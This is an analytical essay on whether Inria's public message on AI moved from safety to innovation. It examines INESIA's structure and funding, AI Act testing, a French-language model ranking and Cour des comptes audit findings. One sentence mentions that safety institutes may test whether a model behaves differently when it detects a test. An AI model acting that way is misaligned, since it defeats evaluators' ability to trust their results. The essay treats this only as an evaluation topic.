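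Inria is more independent of American technology companies than of the French state and French industry. It answers to the ministries for research and industry, and in 2021 it planned to support 100 software start-up projects a year from 2023. A regulator could reasonably trust Inria's assessment of an American chatbot more than the seller's, but still want a second opinion on a product from one of Inria's partners or a project a minister had publicly promised.

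StopCovid was a project of that second kind, and other public researchers gave independent advice on it. Cortier worked at Loria, a laboratory in Nancy that Inria shares with the research organisation CNRS and the University of Lorraine. *On Bluetooth-Based Contact-Tracing Smartphone Applications* (Perrin, 2020), a talk on the principles and controversies of such apps, is also in Inria's open archive. Public researchers can therefore provide independent advice even on Inria's own projects, as long as governments also listen to scientists who disagree with Inria's chief executive.

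## Did Inria's message shift from safety to innovation?

Inria's publications are a better guide to its message than Sportisse's few remarks, because they cover the months before and after the summit as well as the week itself. One reading is that safety gave way to innovation. In February 2025, Inria's AI managers talked about testing models alongside other countries' safety institutes, while the AI chapter of the annual report that June was largely about talent, companies and competitive advantage. Another reading is that little changed, because Inria had long talked about trust, sovereignty and industry together and stressed whichever suited the occasion.

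The second reading fits the evidence better, although it doesn't make Inria's record on safety look good. The institute's work on trust was mostly about whether AI products are reliable and lawful. From the start, it dealt less with the severe risks that worried governments at Bletchley Park, so Inria had little of that agenda to give up.

### Trust and industry before the summit

In its annual report for 2024, Inria quoted Sandrine Mazetier, its deputy chief executive for public policy support, as saying that the state had created the institute to give France strategic autonomy in science and technology. Sovereignty was therefore an old theme for Inria by the time of the summit.

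Trust entered the national AI strategy as part of industrial policy. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the government announced the strategy's second phase. One of its three aims was AI that is trustworthy, frugal (sparing with energy and data) and able to run inside devices such as vehicles. In *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), linked this aim to sectors in which French industry already had strengths. The court added that frugality and trust reflect European social choices and also help AI models to compete and spread.

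Support for French AI companies also predates the summit. After ChatGPT exposed France's dependence on foreign technology, the government moved money towards generative AI. In 2023 it cut the budget of a planned scheme to help smaller firms adopt AI, from €25 million to €10 million. According to the court, the government reasoned that investing in leading French start-ups would spread the technology faster and more widely.

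Inria's joint work on evaluation is more recent. Fabien Le Voyer said in February 2025 that Inria had been working on it with three other public bodies for over a year. They must have started by early 2024, soon enough after the British summit at Bletchley Park that it could have prompted the work.

### The interview of February 2025

Le Voyer was speaking in a joint interview with Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, which Inria Chile republished from Inria's French site. The interview is the best evidence that Inria took the safety agenda seriously. Le Voyer presented the Paris summit as a continuation of the Bletchley Park summit. He said AI safety institutes in different countries could run joint experiments, apply the same tests to a set of models and interpret the results together. They could then compare, for instance, how different cultures judge a model's biases.

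Alahari called evaluation "a central issue", which research teams around the world were exploring "without an organized movement". He said that new models came out every month, and that researchers could not explain to companies or the public how to use them, or whether to use them, without being able to assess their risks, limits and security. This argument supports both safety and adoption, because a company that knows where a model fails can avoid some uses and go ahead with others.

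He also described Inria as "a neutral actor" that had to develop digital trust and work with everybody concerned. Inria's ties to French industry limit that neutrality. In the same interview, Le Voyer promoted Inria's spin-off Probabl and "sovereign" software tools that would meet businesses' needs.

Alahari's other priority was frugality. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had just shown that powerful AI could need fewer resources than many people had assumed. He argued that universities and firms with modest budgets must be able to make progress too. He also warned that DeepSeek's model erased information about the Tiananmen Square protests when users asked about them. He wanted research into better ways of teaching people to check sources and recognise bias.

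If frugality makes a capable model cheap to train and run, more laboratories can study it, but more people can also misuse it, and regulators have more developers to watch. Neither Le Voyer nor Alahari mentioned this drawback. Le Voyer referred to "the risks inherent in advanced AI systems", but neither man discussed weapons or loss of human control.

### How INESIA works

Le Voyer's main evidence of action on safety was INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, which the government launched on 31 January 2025. Four public bodies make up the institute:

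- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, according to LNE (2025)
- PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation at the Economy Ministry
- Inria, which leads the research programme

Two government departments supervise INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) acts on behalf of the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the Economy Ministry. The DGE also hosts the national AI coordinator, so one of INESIA's supervisors has the job of promoting the industry whose products INESIA is to assess.

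INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name and relies on its members' staff and equipment. The arrangement let the government start quickly with experienced organisations, but INESIA could lose some of that support if a member has more urgent work.

Inria's annual report sets out three lines of work. The first, analysing systemic risks to national security, is the closest to the concerns raised at the Bletchley Park summit. The Cour des comptes, discussing the security side of trustworthy AI in general, listed disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the use of AI to make new nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. French policy therefore covered some severe risks that the leaders left out of their declaration.

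The second line is to support AI regulation, and the third is to evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Le Voyer said that INESIA would supply measures, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act. These articles require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, inform users, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure.

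The law leaves much of the measurement open. To test a program that ranks CVs, for example, a tester could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the ranking changes. The tester could also reword the CVs slightly to see whether the results are stable, and check whether a recruiter can understand and overrule the program's advice. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and how many CVs make a fair sample. INESIA is meant to give the authorities that supervise the market reliable methods for such questions.

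An institute that concentrates on the most advanced models, as Britain's did when it opened in 2023, may instead test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Le Voyer called INESIA's wider field "a major difference". INESIA can deal with harms that already affect people in jobs and schools, but it needs expertise in many more products. A team that is good at auditing recruitment software may have little experience of a model that hides its abilities. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models lie outside Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. INESIA's role is to provide the office with expertise.

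The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, European negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The delay gives INESIA's members 16 more months to prepare their tests, but job applicants must wait longer for the protection.

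Both LNE and the French government presented INESIA as a way to encourage the use of AI. LNE wrote that public trust was fundamental to widespread adoption. In the government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press kit from the week of the summit, the prime minister listed INESIA among the ways to create trust so that the French could "tame" AI. The government promised in the kit's title to make France an AI power.

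### The model ranking and the cybersecurity report

Le Voyer mentioned two more results in the field of trust. One was a public ranking of language models in French, which Inria was preparing with the national AI coordinator's team, LNE, the supercomputing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The ranking would include a test using questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

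The ranking did appear, and in November 2025 the Cour des comptes confirmed that Inria had led its development and gave the address of its public page. The ranking meets a practical need, since most developers concentrate on English and a buyer in France may want to know how well a model handles French language and culture. It is weak evidence of safety, because a high score shows that a model can answer exam questions, but not that it will refuse a dangerous request or protect private data. Past exam papers are also easy to find online, so a model may have been trained on the answers.

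The other result was a report on AI's cybersecurity risks, to which Le Voyer said Inria had contributed through INESIA. He did not give its title, but it is probably the ANSSI publication on building trust in AI through an approach to cyber risks, which ANSSI's *Exercice de crise cyber du Sommet de l’IA* (2025) lists among its references. In that later document, from September 2025, ANSSI drew lessons from a cyber crisis exercise it had held for the summit and offered other organisations the scenario and materials in English so that they could run it themselves. ANSSI, which is INESIA's cybersecurity member, thus kept working on cyber risks after the summit, but its work concerned attacks that an organisation can rehearse rather than the loss of control over AI.

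### The annual report and the Franco-German report

The AI chapter of the annual report, published in June 2025, reads very differently from the February interview. Le Voyer appears again, this time with Guillaume Avrin, the government's national AI coordinator. Inria asked them four questions, none of them about risk: how to attract talent and develop leading companies, how France could gain a competitive advantage, how it contributed to clean energy, and how the national strategy worked at European level.

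Le Voyer pointed to €360 million for the nine AI clusters, to France's mathematicians and to its supercomputers. Avrin praised the rapid emergence of "French champions", naming Mistral AI, Dust, H and Poolside, and called France Europe's leading hub for generative AI. Inria chose to publish Avrin's answers, but he was speaking as a government official whose job is to promote the strategy.

Safety was still part of Inria's message. Le Voyer raised INESIA himself when answering the question about Europe, and Inria gave the institute a separate item in the same chapter. Another item described FairGrad, free software from Inria's Lille centre that measures and reduces bias while a model is learning. Elsewhere in the report, AI evaluation was one of the Program Agency's six thematic programmes, alongside fields such as cybersecurity and quantum computing, which suggests that Inria was not abandoning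 the subject.

The difference is also partly due to the purpose of each text. The February interview introduced an international summit at which safety institutes were to cooperate, while an annual report has to show the ministries and partners that fund an institute what their money has achieved. Inria did change its emphasis between the two, but it would be risky to infer a change of policy from that alone.

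The Franco-German report on industrial AI focuses even more on business. Sportisse presented it in Paris on 17 April 2026 with Boris Otto of Germany's Fraunhofer and Cécile Dubarry of the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools. Their three organisations had consulted more than a hundred people from companies and research, and the Institut Mines-Télécom said industry's needs "directly shape" the plans.

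The partners grouped their recommendations under seven headings. Five are sectors: health, manufacturing, energy, food and the media. The other two relate more closely to the arguments made at the summit. Under infrastructure, the partners asked for European cloud services, networks, computing capacity and shared data spaces. Under sovereignty and regulation, they wanted governments to clarify and adapt the rules to reconcile innovation, competitiveness and sovereignty, particularly in applying European law on AI and data.

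The partners also wanted to extend a cybersecurity label for cloud services to data spaces, and to regulate the use of media content for training AI, so they were not calling for deregulation across the board. But the report had no heading for safety. It went to Thomas Courbe, head of the DGE, which helps to supervise INESIA, and to his German counterpart, Beate Baron.

The dates do not support reading the report as the end of a steady move away from safety. The French Embassy in Berlin launched the project in January 2025, the same month the government launched INESIA, so Inria was already working on both industrial competitiveness and evaluation before the summit. The recommendations are also not necessarily Sportisse's own views, since he was presenting the joint work of three organisations.

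### Where the money went

Spending is a useful check on both readings. The government planned to spend €1,055 million on the second phase of the national strategy, from 2023 to 2025. About 65% was for research and higher education, 13% for generative AI, 21% for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, and 1% for helping companies adopt AI. By 30 June 2025, the government had committed €830 million, but recipients had received only €289 million.

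The share for trustworthy AI looks generous until one sees what it contains. The Cour des comptes broke it down as follows:

| Programme | Planned (€ million) | Committed by 30 June 2025 | Paid by 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI projects | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| INESIA: evaluation and security of models | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test facilities for computing on devices | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
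| Frugal AI trials with local authorities | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepGreen, an open platform for embedded AI | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Test facilities for particular sectors | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

More than half the money was for embedded AI projects and microelectronics. INESIA had the third-largest allocation, about 3% of the whole second phase, but it was the only one of the seven programmes to which the government had committed no money. The government had also not named the operator that would manage INESIA's funds.

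There is an innocent explanation for the delay. INESIA was five months old, while the others dated from 2023 or earlier. France 2030 investments above €15 million need approval from a senior committee and the prime minister, which takes several months. Safety was not the only area with delays, as the government had also committed nothing to a €40 million scheme for AI research chairs that it announced in May 2024. INESIA's members could meanwhile draw on their own budgets. Even so, the government had presented INESIA internationally as France's AI safety institute before arranging to fund it, and in November 2025 the court was still asking the government to turn the institute into something concrete.

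The court counted trustworthy AI among the strategy's early successes and noted that France was the only EU country in the international network of AI safety institutes. It did not think that France had neglected trust in favour of innovation. Its sharpest criticism was that the state had done too little to spread AI among companies, public services and schools. The auditors therefore had much the same priorities as the summit's organisers, and their approval does not prove that France was doing enough about severe risks.

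The government instead cited France's standing and the €109 billion of private investment it had announced at the summit. The deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted those claims with the court's findings in *Stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI. Private money for data centres does not make up for slow public spending on evaluation or training.

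The Cour des comptes was fairly positive about Inria's own coordination. It credited the strategy with building strong research centres, and noted that the state had renewed Inria's mandate in April 2024 and extended it to higher education. Inria had also set up the committee the court had recommended in 2023 to involve universities in steering this part of the strategy. But the clusters Inria coordinates received their first funding commitments only at the end of 2024, three years after the government had announced them. Inria's planned platform for continuing education in digital skills never went ahead because it lacked funding.

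The court blamed much of the wider disorder on a structure that left a national coordinator, with little more than one deputy, to bring together many ministries and agencies. It proposed a secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with authority over the bodies involved. Inria's Program Agency would remain in charge of training, research and innovation. The court named Inria among those responsible for nine of its ten recommendations, including one to carry out the commitments on trustworthy AI.
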